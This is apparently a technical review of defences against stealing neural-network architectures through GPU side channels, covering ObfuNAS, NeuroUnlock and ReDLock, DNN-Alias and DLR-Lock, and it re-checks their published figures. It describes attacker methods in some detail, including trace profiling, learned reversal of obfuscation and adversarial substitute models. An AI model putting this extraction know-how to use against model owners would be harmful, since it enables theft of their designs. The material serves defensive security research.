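As in NeurObfuscator, an evolutionary search picks the obfuscated version, but here it minimises the thief's accuracy. Measuring that accuracy would normally require training every candidate. Zhou and colleagues instead used published benchmarks and an already trained network, so evaluating each candidate took almost no time. An owner whose design isn't in a benchmark would have to train the candidates, train one large network that contains them all, or rely on a predictor.

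### Three ways to hamper training

ObfuNAS uses seven changes, grouped into three families. One family scales the network up by widening it, deepening it and enlarging its convolution windows, much as NeurObfuscator does, on the reasoning that bigger networks are harder to train.

Another family of obfuscations replaces operations that have no weights with convolutions. An average-pooling layer with a 3 × 3 window becomes a convolution that computes each output channel from only the matching input channel, with every weight set to 1/9. A skip connection, which carries values past one or more layers unchanged, becomes an identity convolution. The owner sets the right weights by hand, but the thief has to learn them from data. The thief also loses the skip connection, which would have made training easier.

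The last family adds connections and cancels their effect. The owner can add a shortcut and multiply its values by zero, or add a zero-weight layer beside the existing path, as NeurObfuscator does. Suppose that two parallel layers read the same input and the network adds their results:

$$y = W_1 x + W_2 x .$$

The owner adds a shortcut from the output of the first layer to the input of the second, multiplied by zero. A thief who sees the connection but not the zero trains a different network:

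$$y = W_1 x + W_2 (W_1 x + x) .$$

If the weights are plain numbers, with $W_1 = 2$, $W_2 = 3$ and $x = 1$, the owner's network gives 5 and the thief's gives 11. The gradients, which tell the training procedure how to adjust each weight, also change. In the original, both are simply $x$. In the thief's network they are

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial W_1} = x + W_2 x , \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial W_2} = x + W_1 x ,$$

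so each depends on the other layer's weight. Zhou and colleagues argue that this interference makes the network harder to train.

The argument is weak on its own. Any two consecutive layers interfere in this way, yet deep networks train well, and designers add shortcuts because they tend to help. The case for added connections therefore depends on the measured accuracies.

In the other two families, the owner runs the obfuscated architecture with weights that match the original's accuracy, so a thief who trains that architecture does worse only if training fails to find equally good weights. A shortcut multiplied by zero can be an exception, because a thief who treats it as an ordinary addition may be training a network that cannot reproduce the original function with any weights.

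### An imitation of swish

Deepening works with ReLU, but some of the networks that Zhou and colleagues tested use swish:

$$\mathrm{swish}(x) = x \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}} .$$

Like the sigmoid, swish gives a different result the second time, so an inserted layer with its own swish would change the output. ObfuNAS gives the inserted layer an imitation instead:

$$t = 1 + e^{-x} , \qquad \mathrm{fake\_swish}(x) = x \cdot \frac{t}{t} = x .$$

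The imitation uses an exponential, an addition and a division, as swish does, so it should take about as long. Zhou and colleagues expect an attacker who identifies activation functions by their timing to mistake it for swish, though they give no timings. The exponential can overflow, a weakness shared by the formula for zero that Marson and colleagues suggest. For $x$ below about −88, the result is not a number (NaN), while real swish gives zero. A compiler that simplifies fractions might also replace $t/t$ with 1, which would remove the disguise.

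### What the thief's accuracy was

In 2022, Zhou and colleagues tested ObfuNAS on three collections of image classifiers, but not on transformers. AlphaNet is one large network trained on ImageNet, from which smaller networks can be cut. NAS-Bench-101 contains the measured CIFAR-10 accuracies of its architectures. NAS-Bench-301 covers about $10^{18}$ architectures, far too many to train, so a trained predictor estimates their CIFAR-10 accuracy.

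The table shows each architecture's accuracy and its operations per inference (in millions). The ObfuNAS and NeurObfuscator columns show what a thief would get by training the obfuscated network, with no limit on computation in the search. The two AlphaNet rows are the smallest and largest of eight.

| Victim | Original | ObfuNAS | NeurObfuscator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaNet A0 | 77.78% at 203 | 77.41% at 267 | 77.96% at 342 |
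| AlphaNet A6 | 80.82% at 709 | 80.85% at 795 | 81.23% at 983 |
| NAS-Bench-101, 1 | 84.61% at 38 | 82.65% at 38 | 87.11% at 203 |
| NAS-Bench-101, 2 | 89.63% at 129 | 87.02% at 146 | 91.73% at 549 |
| NAS-Bench-101, 3 | 93.67% at 447 | 92.94% at 447 | 93.53% at 532 |
| NAS-Bench-301, 1 | 92.86% at 27 | 91.74% at 40 | 92.87% at 28 |
| NAS-Bench-301, 2 | 93.81% at 33 | 92.46% at 49 | 93.76% at 35 |
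| NAS-Bench-301, 3 | 94.46% at 43 | 93.14% at 57 | 94.41% at 44 |
| NAS-Bench-301, 4 | 94.69% at 60 | 93.68% at 72 | 94.65% at 63 |

(For the last NeurObfuscator entry, the main results in the paper give 95.65%. That is probably a misprint, since the ablation gives 94.65% at the same operation count.)

The headline result is for the second NAS-Bench-101 network, where the thief loses 2.6 points of accuracy and the owner performs 14% more operations. On the other two networks from that benchmark, the thief loses 2.0 and 0.7 points, and the owner performs no extra operations.

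ObfuNAS gave almost no protection on AlphaNet, where it could only scale networks up. Across the eight networks, the thief lost 0.05 points of accuracy on average and gained slightly in three cases, while the owner needed 12% to 39% more operations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlphaNet's residual connections make larger versions easy to train. If so, scaling up would do little to protect most modern networks, including transformers, because they have residual connections too. But AlphaNet is an imperfect test because its small and large versions share weights that the developers trained together, whereas a thief would train one architecture from scratch.

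### Which changes did the work

Zhou and colleagues also tested each family of obfuscations separately. On NAS-Bench-101, adding connections lowered the thief's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points without adding any counted operations. Scaling up lowered it by 0.7 to 1.4 points and required 2% to 26% more operations. On NAS-Bench-301, replacing pooling and skip connections lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.3 points and required 14% to 47% more operations, while larger windows changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 points.

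The added connections probably didn't lower accuracy by making the thief's network smaller, because the operation counts stayed the same. They could have done so in principle. *NAS-Bench-101* splits channels between branches, as *Generative Adversarial Neural Architecture Search* (2021) explains, so an extra connection can leave some layers with fewer channels. A function-preserving change can't reduce accuracy in this way.

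The choice of victims matters more. Zhou and colleagues picked the networks with the best accuracy for their operation count, which they considered most worth protecting. No other architecture in the benchmark with the same count could be more accurate, so a change that added no operations was almost certain to reduce accuracy. If a network were merely good for its size, an added shortcut might improve it.

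Chance probably widened the gap as well. White, Nolen and Savani (2020), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, note that the same architecture reaches different accuracies depending on its random starting weights. The victims had the highest scores for their size, and the search looked for obfuscated versions with the lowest scores, so some of the difference might disappear if a thief trained the stolen network again.

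The comparison with NeurObfuscator is also less one-sided than it appears. Zhou and colleagues claim an advantage of 4.7 points (87.02% against 91.73% in the table), but the 91.73% network performs more than four times as many operations as the original. Li and colleagues designed NeurObfuscator for a small latency budget, which would rule out such a network. On NAS-Bench-301, NeurObfuscator's versions needed only 2% to 6% more operations, and their accuracy was within 0.05 points of the original. These results still support the basic objection to NeurObfuscator, since a thief who trained one of these networks would lose almost no accuracy.

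Zhou and colleagues left NeurObfuscator's changes to fusion and schedules out of the comparison. They assume a thief who reads the architecture perfectly, so changes that affect only the trace wouldn't have made a difference.

### A thief who edits the stolen network

ObfuNAS assumes that the thief trains the extracted network exactly as it is. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, set a stricter standard in their work on language models. They define the cost of adapting a protected model $g$ to a performance level $p$ as that of the attacker's cheapest method:

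$$C(g \to p) = \min_{\mathcal{A}} C(\mathcal{A}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{perf}(\mathcal{A}(g)) \ge p .$$

The methods $\mathcal{A}$ include removing parts of the network and searching for better settings. Every failed trial counts towards the thief's effort. ObfuNAS reports the result of only one method.

A thief who suspected dummy shortcuts could put a trainable multiplier on each one. Training could then reduce a multiplier to zero, which would restore the owner's original network. This adds only one number per shortcut. Sakamoto and colleagues use multipliers that start at zero in their very deep networks, so the technique is practical.

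The thief could also use architecture search. White and colleagues studied its simplest form, hill climbing, which trains every architecture that differs from the current one by a single operation or connection, moves to the best, and repeats. A NAS-Bench-101 architecture has at most 31 such neighbours, 21 from adding or removing a connection and 10 from replacing one of five operations with either of two alternatives. If ObfuNAS has added one shortcut, the original network is one of these neighbours, so the thief would find it, or something better, by training at most 31 small networks.

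Hill climbing can also work from worse starting points. On NAS-Bench-201, a smaller benchmark with 15,625 architectures, White and colleagues found that 47% of all starting points led to the best architecture in about five steps when they averaged out the noise in training. With normal noise, 7% did. Five steps require training up to about 130 networks. But a thief can start from a random architecture, as White and colleagues did, without stealing anything. Nobody seems to have measured how much time starting from an ObfuNAS-protected network would save.

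This kind of search takes little compute for small classifiers. For a large model, a single training run could cost more than the thief hoped to save, which would make ObfuNAS a better deterrent. But the owner has the same difficulty, because finding the version that trains worst also requires estimating how well many versions train.

### Multiplying by zero takes time

Zhou and colleagues say that added shortcuts don't increase latency, but they counted operations and didn't measure time. Their count appears to leave out the multiplications and additions that the shortcuts need.

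A shortcut adds little arithmetic. A 3 × 3 convolution with 128 input and 128 output channels on a 32 × 32 feature map needs about 151 million multiplications. A shortcut around it needs about 131,000 multiplications and as many additions, less than 0.2% as much. But the shortcut can move almost as much data as the convolution. If the addition runs as a separate kernel, it reads two feature maps and writes one, about 393,000 values in total. The convolution reads one map and its weights and writes one map, about 410,000 values. Fusing the addition with another kernel would reduce the shortcut's memory traffic, but the GPU would still have to keep the earlier feature map and read it again.

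Recent measurements on transformers show that operation counts can be a misleading guide to running time. Sakamoto and colleagues replaced parts of the Qwen3 language models with long chains of small layers that need about the same number of operations. On NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, each chain took roughly two to five times as long as the part it replaced, even with a kernel written specially for it. For the 8-billion-parameter model with the longest chains, processing a prompt took 1.22 times as long for sequences of 32,768 tokens and 2.35 times as long for sequences of 1,024. Adding two or three shortcuts would have a much smaller effect, but an owner would have to time the network to know how much it slowed down.

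Some hardware might also reveal the shortcuts. Che and Wang note that several accelerators save time by reading and writing only non-zero values. Storing a feature map multiplied by zero on such a chip would produce almost no memory traffic, so an observer could recognise the connection as a dummy. A compiler could also remove the shortcuts, just as it could remove NeurObfuscator's additions of zero.

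### Would a loss of one to three points deter anyone?

A fall in accuracy from 89.63% to 87.02% means about 130 errors in 1,000 images instead of 104, a quarter more. Zhou and colleagues say that even one point matters a great deal in architecture search. That is true for researchers competing on a benchmark, where many designs are almost equally good, but a thief can also try to improve the training. Lopes and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a well-designed training procedure usually affects final accuracy more than the search method does. ObfuNAS assumes that the thief trains the network as well as the owner would, but a thief with a better procedure might recover the missing points.

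The loss matters more to a thief who needs an efficient network, such as one for a phone or a car. The victim network in the headline example is valuable because it reaches 89.63% accuracy with 129 million operations. The stolen version is less accurate and slower, so the thief would do better to use a public architecture, which is the outcome the owner wants.

ObfuNAS might do little against a thief who wants to craft adversarial examples, because that thief needs a copy that is similar to the victim's network more than one that is accurate. A copy that differs from the original by one shortcut would probably still work. NeurObfuscator's larger structural changes could protect better against this attack, though neither team tested this.

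### Later defences aimed at the thief's result

*ArchLock* (Zhou, Ren and Xu, 2024), by the same three researchers, takes the idea further by designing the network itself to be less useful to a thief who wants it for a different task from the owner's. It searches for architectures that do well on the owner's task and badly on others. To avoid training each candidate, the search uses a predictor that compares two architectures based on quick measurements of untrained networks. ArchLock can also simulate other tasks when the owner doesn't know which one the thief has in mind.

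For an owner working on CIFAR-100, an ordinary search found an architecture that reached 73.25% accuracy on that task and 46.5% on the thief's, a set of tiny photographs in 120 classes. When ArchLock was given the thief's task, its architecture reached 71.23% for the owner and 37.27% for the thief. Without that information, it reached 71.18% and 41.47%. ArchLock therefore lowered the owner's accuracy by about two points and the thief's by five to nine. The paper's headline reduction of up to 30% on this benchmark refers to an architecture's rank among all the candidates, not to accuracy. ObfuNAS, by contrast, leaves the owner's accuracy unchanged. These results again cover only image tasks.

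Sakamoto and colleagues apply the idea to language models with public weights, aiming to make further training take a lot of computing resources. Their method, DLR-Lock, replaces each MLP, the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately, with a chain of 140 to 150 small layers trained to imitate it. Training uses much more memory than running the model because it needs the results of all the layers, not just the current one.

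In tests on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, further training never brought the locked model to the original's best loss, while the original reached the locked model's best loss with at least 6.4 times less computation. This suggests that adding layers can hamper training despite residual connections, if the owner adds far more layers than ObfuNAS did on AlphaNet. Locking the model lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 40.3% to 36.8%. An attacker can also train ordinary MLPs to imitate the chains. This takes about as much computation as locking the model did, but the attacker has to do it only once and can then share the result.

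DLR-Lock works because the attacker wants the published weights, which fit only the awkward architecture. It doesn't hide anything from a side channel. A thief who has read an architecture from a trace has no weights to preserve, so if the trace shows a chain of 143 small layers where a transformer normally has an MLP, the thief could put the MLP back and train an ordinary transformer.

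## NeuroUnlock and ReDLock: an attacker who learns to reverse the obfuscation

Someone who knows what a transformer looks like can replace a strange chain of small layers by hand. NeuroUnlock, which Ahmadi and colleagues presented in July 2022, automates this kind of repair for image classifiers. The attacker runs the defender's obfuscation tool on many networks and trains a model to turn the obfuscated versions back into the originals.

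### Obfuscation as a translation problem

The attack has two stages. The first is a model like DeepSniffer's, which predicts a layer sequence from a trace. Ahmadi and colleagues trained it on 5,000 random, unobfuscated image classifiers running on an RTX 2080 Ti. If the victim is obfuscated, this stage can at best produce the obfuscated sequence.

The second stage is a translation model of the kind built for human languages. Ahmadi and colleagues generated 2,000 more random networks, obfuscated them with NeurObfuscator, recorded their traces and ran the predictor on them. They paired each inferred sequence with the original network and trained the translator on four fifths of the pairs.

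In these sequences, each layer is a word made up of several tokens. For example, "conv2d 3 64 3 1 1" is a convolution with 3 input channels, 64 output channels, a 3 × 3 window, a stride of 1 and padding of 1. An encoder reads the whole obfuscated sequence, and a decoder writes out the recovered network token by token. An attention mechanism gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter most at each step, which helps with long sequences.

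Suppose the original network contains these two layers:

- conv2d 64 128 3 1 1
- conv2d 128 128 3 1 1

The tool splits the first by output channel and inserts an identity convolution after it. Leaving out the concatenation, a perfect reading would be:

- conv2d 64 64 3 1 1
- conv2d 64 64 3 1 1
- conv2d 128 128 1 1 0
- conv2d 128 128 3 1 1

The second layer writes 64 channels but the third reads 128, so the first two are probably halves of one layer. The third has a 1 × 1 window and as many output channels as input channels, which is typical of NeurObfuscator's deepening. A person could write rules for both cases, but the translator learns them from examples. It can also use the surrounding layers, which helps because some networks, such as MobileNet, have 1 × 1 convolutions in their original design.

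Training on inferred sequences has another advantage for the attacker. If the predictor regularly reads a certain split as three layers instead of two, the translator can learn to correct that too. (Ahmadi and colleagues describe the pairs this way in one place, but elsewhere they describe taking the sequences from the networks' code, which would not teach the translator about misreadings.)

### Why a search for cheap changes leaves a pattern

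Given an obfuscated sequence $B$, the attacker wants the most probable original $A$:

$$\hat{A} = \arg\max_{A} \; P(A)\, P(B \mid A) .$$

$P(A)$ is how common design $A$ is, and $P(B \mid A)$ is how often the tool turns $A$ into $B$. The attacker can learn about $P(B \mid A)$ by running the tool many times, which is easiest when the tool makes similar choices each time.

NeurObfuscator's search tends to repeat the same patterns because it first uses the effective changes that add the least overhead. Li and colleagues found that splitting adds much less overhead than skipping, and their tool splits layers only into two or four equal parts. An attacker who has seen a thousand obfuscated networks has therefore seen the same few patterns many times.

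Two searches on the same network can end differently because the genetic algorithm starts from random settings, so the obfuscation isn't literally deterministic, although Ahmadi and colleagues call it that. The attacker can still learn which changes are likely. The search's tendency to choose changes that add little overhead plausibly explains NeuroUnlock's success, but Ahmadi and colleagues didn't test this directly or report how often the search chose each change.

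### What the attacker needs

NeuroUnlock requires system privileges on the machine with the victim's GPU, because Ahmadi and colleagues collect traces with Nsight Compute. The attacker can also send inputs to the victim and see the labels it returns, and has a public dataset for training the stolen architecture.

The attacker also needs the obfuscation tool. This is realistic for NeurObfuscator, whose code is public, but the experiment gave the attacker more than the code. NeurObfuscator uses trained predictors to guide its search, and Ahmadi and colleagues trained these themselves on the same GPU they used for the attack. They then used the same set-up to produce both the translator's training examples and the test networks. A real owner would train different predictors and might choose a different latency budget, so the search could produce different changes. The experiment doesn't show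 how much this would hinder the translator.

Ahmadi and colleagues also assume that the attacker recovers every layer's size perfectly, on the grounds that the method used in DeepSniffer is about 98% accurate. But half of NeurObfuscator's changes are meant to make the attacker get those sizes wrong. In the example above, the attacker recognised the split because 64 and 64 add up to 128. If obfuscation made the two halves look like 91 and 177 channels, the attacker would lose that clue. An attacker could also train on networks with disguised sizes, but NeuroUnlock's results don't cover this.

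### How much of the architecture came back

On 200 random networks obfuscated with NeurObfuscator, the predictor alone had an average LER of 0.62, and adding translation lowered it to 0.20. For a 12-layer network, that is a drop from seven or eight mistakes to two or three. On four standard CIFAR-10 classifiers (VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32), translation lowered the average from 0.64 to 0.31. The recovered networks differed from the obfuscated versions by an LER of about 0.7, so they were much closer to the originals.

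The standard networks may have been harder partly because they were unlike the training examples. To make those examples, Ahmadi and colleagues generated random networks with 4 to 12 convolutions, then replaced some of the convolutions with blocks from ResNet and MobileNet. ResNet-32, by comparison, has 31 convolutions. A larger and more varied training set might have helped the attacker, who can generate as many examples as time allows.

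An LER of 0.31 is still worse than the 0.11 from guessing VGG-11 when the network is VGG-13. But an attacker could compare the recovered sequence with a list of public designs and choose the closest. Even with several errors, a recovered VGG would probably resemble other VGGs more than a ResNet, although the attacker might pick the wrong VGG. Ahmadi and colleagues didn't try this. It could turn a partial recovery into an exact one, but only if the network's design is public.

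### A stolen VGG-11 and a free ResNet-34

Ahmadi and colleagues tested how useful the recovered architecture was by using it to attack VGG-11. They trained substitute models on the victim model's outputs for CIFAR-10 images, used the substitutes to make adversarial examples, and counted how many of these the victim misclassified.

| Substitute model | Success rate against VGG-11 |
|---|---|
| Original VGG-11 architecture | 98% |
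| ResNet-34 (public) | 88% |
| Recovered by NeuroUnlock | 75% (average 51.7%) |
| Inception-V3 (public) | 48% |
| GoogleNet (public) | 14% |
| Obfuscated by NeurObfuscator | 0.3% |

Ahmadi and colleagues emphasise the rise from 0.3% to 75%. They also report an average of 51.7%, so 75% appears to be the best result. The average is only slightly above the result for Inception-V3.

ResNet-34 did better than both figures. An attacker could have downloaded it and skipped the profiling, the obfuscation tool and the translator. Even stealing the architecture perfectly would have added only 10 points.

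In their 2023 paper on DNN-Alias, which includes the same three public networks, Ahmadi and colleagues reply that an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can't tell which family to choose. But the attacker they assume can query the victim, and could try all three and keep the one that works. Limiting or monitoring queries would make this harder.

The stolen architecture helped more in DeepSniffer's experiment, where attacks using it succeeded 75.9% of the time, against 43% for attacks using substitutes from the victim's own family. That test counted only images pushed into a chosen class, whereas NeuroUnlock's counted any wrong answer, which is easier to cause and should make a public substitute more useful. Each experiment had only one victim, which was a public design. The architecture seems to be of little use to an attacker who only wants to make such a classifier fail.

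The 0.3% is also weak evidence of how well obfuscation hides an architecture, because that substitute never learned to classify images. Its accuracy stayed near 10%, which is chance for ten classes, so adversarial examples made with it were unlikely to fool a working classifier.

### ReDLock: a coin toss for every change

Ahmadi and colleagues proposed ReDLock in the same paper as a defence against their own attack. It applies splitting, skipping and deepening to each layer independently, each with a probability of one half. A layer therefore has a 12.5% chance of receiving no changes, 37.5% of receiving one, 37.5% of receiving two and 12.5% of receiving all three. ReDLock produces 20 versions of the network in this way, runs the trace-reading attack on each, and keeps the one with the highest LER.

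| Test networks (2022) | Defence | LER before translation | LER after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random classifiers | NeurObfuscator | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 200 random classifiers | ReDLock | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Four standard classifiers | NeurObfuscator | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Four standard classifiers | ReDLock | 0.74 | 0.64 |

The translator recovered much less from ReDLock's networks. The success rate of adversarial examples was also lower, at 40% on average after recovery. But the LER still fell, so the claim that machine learning can't learn ReDLock's obfuscation is too strong. The result comes from one fairly small translator and at most 1,600 training pairs. Even before translation, ReDLock's LER falls short of the paper's own standard of close to or above 1.

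ReDLock roughly doubled the latency of the four standard networks, while NeurObfuscator multiplied it by 1.37. Ahmadi and colleagues call ReDLock's overhead slightly higher, but an extra 100% is nearly three times an extra 37%. The doubling is about what Li and colleagues' single-layer tests would predict. Taking the middle of each range, splitting adds about 35% to a layer's time, deepening 64% and skipping 100%. If each has a one-in-two chance, the expected increase is

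$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(35\% + 64\% + 100\%) \approx 100\% .$$

The difference in latency makes the comparison hard to interpret. ReDLock's choices are more random than NeurObfuscator's, but it also makes more changes, including high-latency ones that NeurObfuscator tends to avoid. Either could explain why the translator did worse. Ahmadi and colleagues would have had to compare the two tools at the same latency to isolate the effect of randomness.

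### Where the 2.16 comes from

The paper's headline claim is that ReDLock is 2.16 times more resilient to NeuroUnlock. Ahmadi and colleagues say they got this number by comparing the LERs after translation on the four standard networks. The printed averages give

$$\frac{0.64}{0.31} \approx 2.06 .$$

Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because the largest ratio consistent with the rounded averages is 0.645/0.305, or about 2.11. Ahmadi and colleagues may have calculated a ratio for each network and averaged the four, which can give a different result from dividing the averages. They also express the gain as 46%, which is close to 1/2.16, so that figure seems to be NeurObfuscator's LER as a share of ReDLock's.

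Other reasonable measures favour ReDLock more. On the random networks the ratio is 3.0. Resilience can also be measured by how little the translator lowers the LER. On the standard networks, the reduction was 0.33 for NeurObfuscator and 0.10 for ReDLock, a factor of 3.3. The 2.16 can't be reproduced exactly from the averages, but it doesn't exaggerate the difference between the two tools. It does leave out the difference in latency.

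### Is the overhead of NeurObfuscator 2% or 37%?

Li and colleagues reported a latency overhead of 2% for NeurObfuscator, while Ahmadi and colleagues measured 37%. The results most likely differ because the user sets the overhead budget, and the two groups chose different ones. The NeuroUnlock paper doesn't give the budget for its runs, but the 2023 paper compares NeurObfuscator with DNN-Alias at budgets of 20% and 60%. An average overhead of 37% would be consistent with similar budgets.

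The networks and hardware also differ. Li and colleagues' best-known result is for ResNet-18 with ImageNet-sized inputs on an RTX 3090, whereas Ahmadi and colleagues used small CIFAR-10 networks on an RTX 2080 Ti. Small kernels can leave much of a GPU idle, and fixed overheads can take up a larger share of their running time, so an added kernel might slow a small network by a larger percentage.

However, a larger budget doesn't explain the lower LER, because it should have raised the error. Ahmadi and colleagues measured an average LER of 0.64 with 37% extra latency, compared with 2.44 and 2% for ResNet-18. The predictors are a more likely cause. Much of the 2.44 seems to come from misreadings by three particular predictors, and another predictor on another GPU would make different mistakes. Ahmadi and colleagues also list only splitting, skipping and deepening as NeurObfuscator's sequence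 changes, not selective fusion. If they left fusion out of their runs, they removed one of the two most effective changes in Li and colleagues' tests, and the one that works mainly by causing misreadings.

An owner can't count on an LER of 2.44 at 2% overhead. The single-layer timings are a better guide to the overhead of real structural changes. By those timings, splitting every convolution into four would increase running time by slightly more than 37%.

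### Does an obfuscated network train?

Ahmadi and colleagues took the VGG-11 that NeurObfuscator had obfuscated and trained it for 30 epochs (passes through the training data), and it learned nothing. In the same year, however, Zhou and colleagues found that architectures obfuscated by NeurObfuscator trained about as well as the originals or better.

The training procedures were very different. Zhou and colleagues took most of their accuracies from benchmarks of networks that other researchers had carefully trained or modelled. Ahmadi and colleagues trained every network for 30 epochs at the same learning rate, and even the original VGG-11 reached only about 70% validation accuracy. Plain stacks of layers like VGG become harder to train as they get deeper, while the AlphaNet networks that Zhou and colleagues studied have residual connections that make depth easier to train. An attacker who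 saw chance-level accuracy would probably change the learning rate or add normalisation before giving up.

Depth can't be the whole explanation. The version obfuscated with ReDLock ran more slowly than NeurObfuscator's version, so it presumably had more added work, yet it still trained, though more slowly. An unlucky architecture or random start could explain a single failure.

A misread trace is another possible cause. The 2023 tests of DNN-Alias provide some evidence for this, because an obfuscated VGG-11 trained normally but the architecture that the attacker inferred from its trace did not. A predictor's mistakes can produce a network that no designer would build, while the true obfuscated network works with the right weights. The NeuroUnlock paper doesn't make clear whether the true or the inferred network was trained. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker reads the trace perfectly,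 so they never train a misread architecture.

The two findings are therefore compatible. A thief who reads the obfuscated network correctly and trains it well will often get a good classifier, but may get nothing after misreading it or using a poor training procedure. An owner shouldn't rely on these failures, since a better predictor or more careful training could prevent them.

### Keeping the choice secret instead of the method

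NeurObfuscator's code is public, and even a private tool can leak. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the owner should therefore rely on a secret key rather than on the tool's secrecy. For an obfuscation tool, the key can be a set of random choices.

If the tool always turned a given network into the same obfuscated version, the attacker wouldn't need a translator. They could run the tool on every popular architecture and look for the resulting trace. ReDLock's random choices make this much harder. VGG-11 has 11 layers with weights, and three coin tosses for each give $2^{33}$ combinations, or about 8.6 billion. Keeping the best of 20 versions makes any one combination at most 20 times more likely, so the attacker still can't usefully enumerate them.

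But a large number of possible versions isn't enough, because the attacker only has to recognise ReDLock's changes afterwards, not predict them. In terms of the formula above, randomness spreads $P(B \mid A)$ over many obfuscated versions $B$, but it protects the original only if other plausible originals could have produced the same $B$. For example, two halves of 64 channels still suggest an original layer of 128, whether the split was chosen by a search or at random. Shrivastava and Sarangi make the related argument that even when the noise settings are part of a secret key, an attacker still has side information about what networks of a given kind usually look like.

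Randomness also uses part of the latency budget. By the single-layer timings above, applying each change with probability $p$ increases the running time by a fraction of about $2p$, so a 2% overhead allows a probability of only 1%. The 33 choices for VGG-11 would then contain fewer than 3 bits of randomness, equivalent to choosing among about six versions. A 20% overhead allows about 15 bits. These estimates treat the changes as independent and assume the timings carry over to other hardware, but they suggest that an obfuscator with a very small latency budget can't make its choices very unpredictable. Using only the changes that add the least latency would help somewhat, but would make the results more predictable.

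### One random choice or a new one for every run

ReDLock makes its random choices before compilation, so every inference runs the same compiled network and leaves the same trace. The attacker therefore has only one obfuscated version to work from.

An owner might expect better protection from choosing again for every run. For an architecture, this can make things worse. Suppose the program applied ReDLock's coin tosses afresh at each inference, and the attacker could read each trace correctly. A genuine layer would be present in every run, either whole or in parts, while an inserted layer would appear in only about half. The chance of an inserted layer appearing in all of $n$ runs is

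$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n} ,$$

or about 0.1% for ten runs. A split layer would run whole about half the time, which would reveal its true form. Ten traces could thus expose nearly all the changes, with no need for a translation model. Errors in reading the traces would increase the number required.

The same problem arises if a company gives each customer a differently obfuscated copy of the same network and the customers compare traces. Giving every customer the same randomly obfuscated copy avoids this, but then one successful reversal reveals the design that all customers share.

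*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes a similar risk for systems that disguise a language model's weights before handing them to an untrusted GPU. It warns that refreshing the secret keys gives the attacker several disguised versions to compare, which may make the weights easier to recover. That attack uses the disguised weights themselves rather than a side channel, but in both cases each new disguise covers the same secret.

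Renewing the obfuscation works better when it also changes the secret. *ObfusBFA* (2025) obfuscates networks to stop attackers from flipping vulnerable bits in memory, and proposes updating the obfuscation periodically. Each update moves the vulnerable bits, so an attacker who has located one must start again. Renewal doesn't change the original architecture, so it is of no use once an attacker has recovered that architecture.

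### Adaptive attacks since 2022

No later published attack seems to retrain both the trace reader and the translator on obfuscated networks. NeuroUnlock's first stage was trained only on ordinary networks, so its results may understate what an adaptive attacker could do. Ahmadi and colleagues planned to extend the attack to transformers and to the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet datasets, but apparently no results on transformers have been published.

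*Defensive ML* (2023) cites earlier work in which learned attacks got around added noise, masking and shuffling, though mostly to extract other kinds of secret. Shrivastava and Sarangi say that in 2024 they broke defences including NeurObfuscator and ObfuNAS, which they treat as adding noise with a fixed average. That description fits poorly, since both tools choose different changes for each network and then leave them fixed, so there is no new noise to average out and no universal constant to leak. Shrivastava and Sarangi are more convincing when they argue, in the same paper, that splitting and fusing layers enlarge the attacker's search only moderately, because these changes don't hide the underlying amounts and timing of memory traffic.

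Adaptive testing is still uncommon, as the 2026 work on language-model weights shows. That work attacks existing obfuscation methods and proposes its own defence, but tests the defence only against the existing attack, without adapting the attack to it. The DNN-Alias paper reports the only further published test of NeuroUnlock against a new defence. NeuroUnlock left an average LER of 0.9 on networks whose layers had been balanced to look alike.

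## DNN-Alias: making all layers look alike

DNN-Alias, which Ahmadi and colleagues proposed in 2023, produced those balanced networks. NeurObfuscator and ReDLock both pick the version of a network that most misleads a particular trained predictor, so a different predictor might still identify the architecture correctly. DNN-Alias is designed to remove the differences that every predictor relies on. If a convolution and a pooling layer take the same time and move the same amount of data, no attacker can use those measurements to tell them apart, however good the predictor is.

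DNN-Alias uses three of NeurObfuscator's changes (splitting, skipping and deepening) and searches for the combination that makes the kernels most alike. The search needs no simulated attacker, so the owner doesn't have to train predictors for each new device. But it does run every candidate on the GPU under a profiler, so Ahmadi and colleagues' claim that DNN-Alias doesn't profile the hardware is true only of profiling in advance.

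### Standard deviation as a measure of leakage

For each feature in the trace, such as cycles, data read or data written, the tool calculates the standard deviation across the network's $N$ kernels:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the value for kernel $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the mean. The search tries to minimise the sum of these standard deviations over all the features.

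Take an invented network whose four kernels last 40, 20, 20 and 8 microseconds. The mean is 22, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{18^2 + 2^2 + 2^2 + 14^2}{3}} \approx 13.3 .$$

The owner splits the largest layer into two kernels of 25 microseconds each, since the halves of a split layer together take longer than the whole. The owner also pads the smallest layer until it takes 15. The trace is now 25, 25, 20, 20 and 15, with a mean of 21 and a standard deviation of 4.2. The spread has fallen by 68%, and the total time has risen from 88 to 105 microseconds, or 19%. (DNN-Alias doesn't pad layers itself. An owner could do so by widening them or adding zeros to their output.)

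On ResNet-20, DNN-Alias reduced the standard deviation of kernel time by 32%, from about 80,300 cycles to 54,400. The early convolutions originally stood out from the fully connected layers at the end, and splitting those convolutions narrowed the gap. Ahmadi and colleagues call the two kinds of layer almost indistinguishable afterwards, although about two thirds of the original spread in kernel time remained.

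Part of such a fall can come from making kernels smaller without making them more alike. If the owner split every kernel in the invented network in half, the trace would be 20, 20, 10, 10, 10, 10, 4 and 4, and the standard deviation would be 6.1, less than half its original value. An attacker would still see the same proportions, with each kernel appearing as two equal halves. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean would correct for the change in kernel size. Splitting the kernels lowers this ratio only from 0.60 to 0.56.

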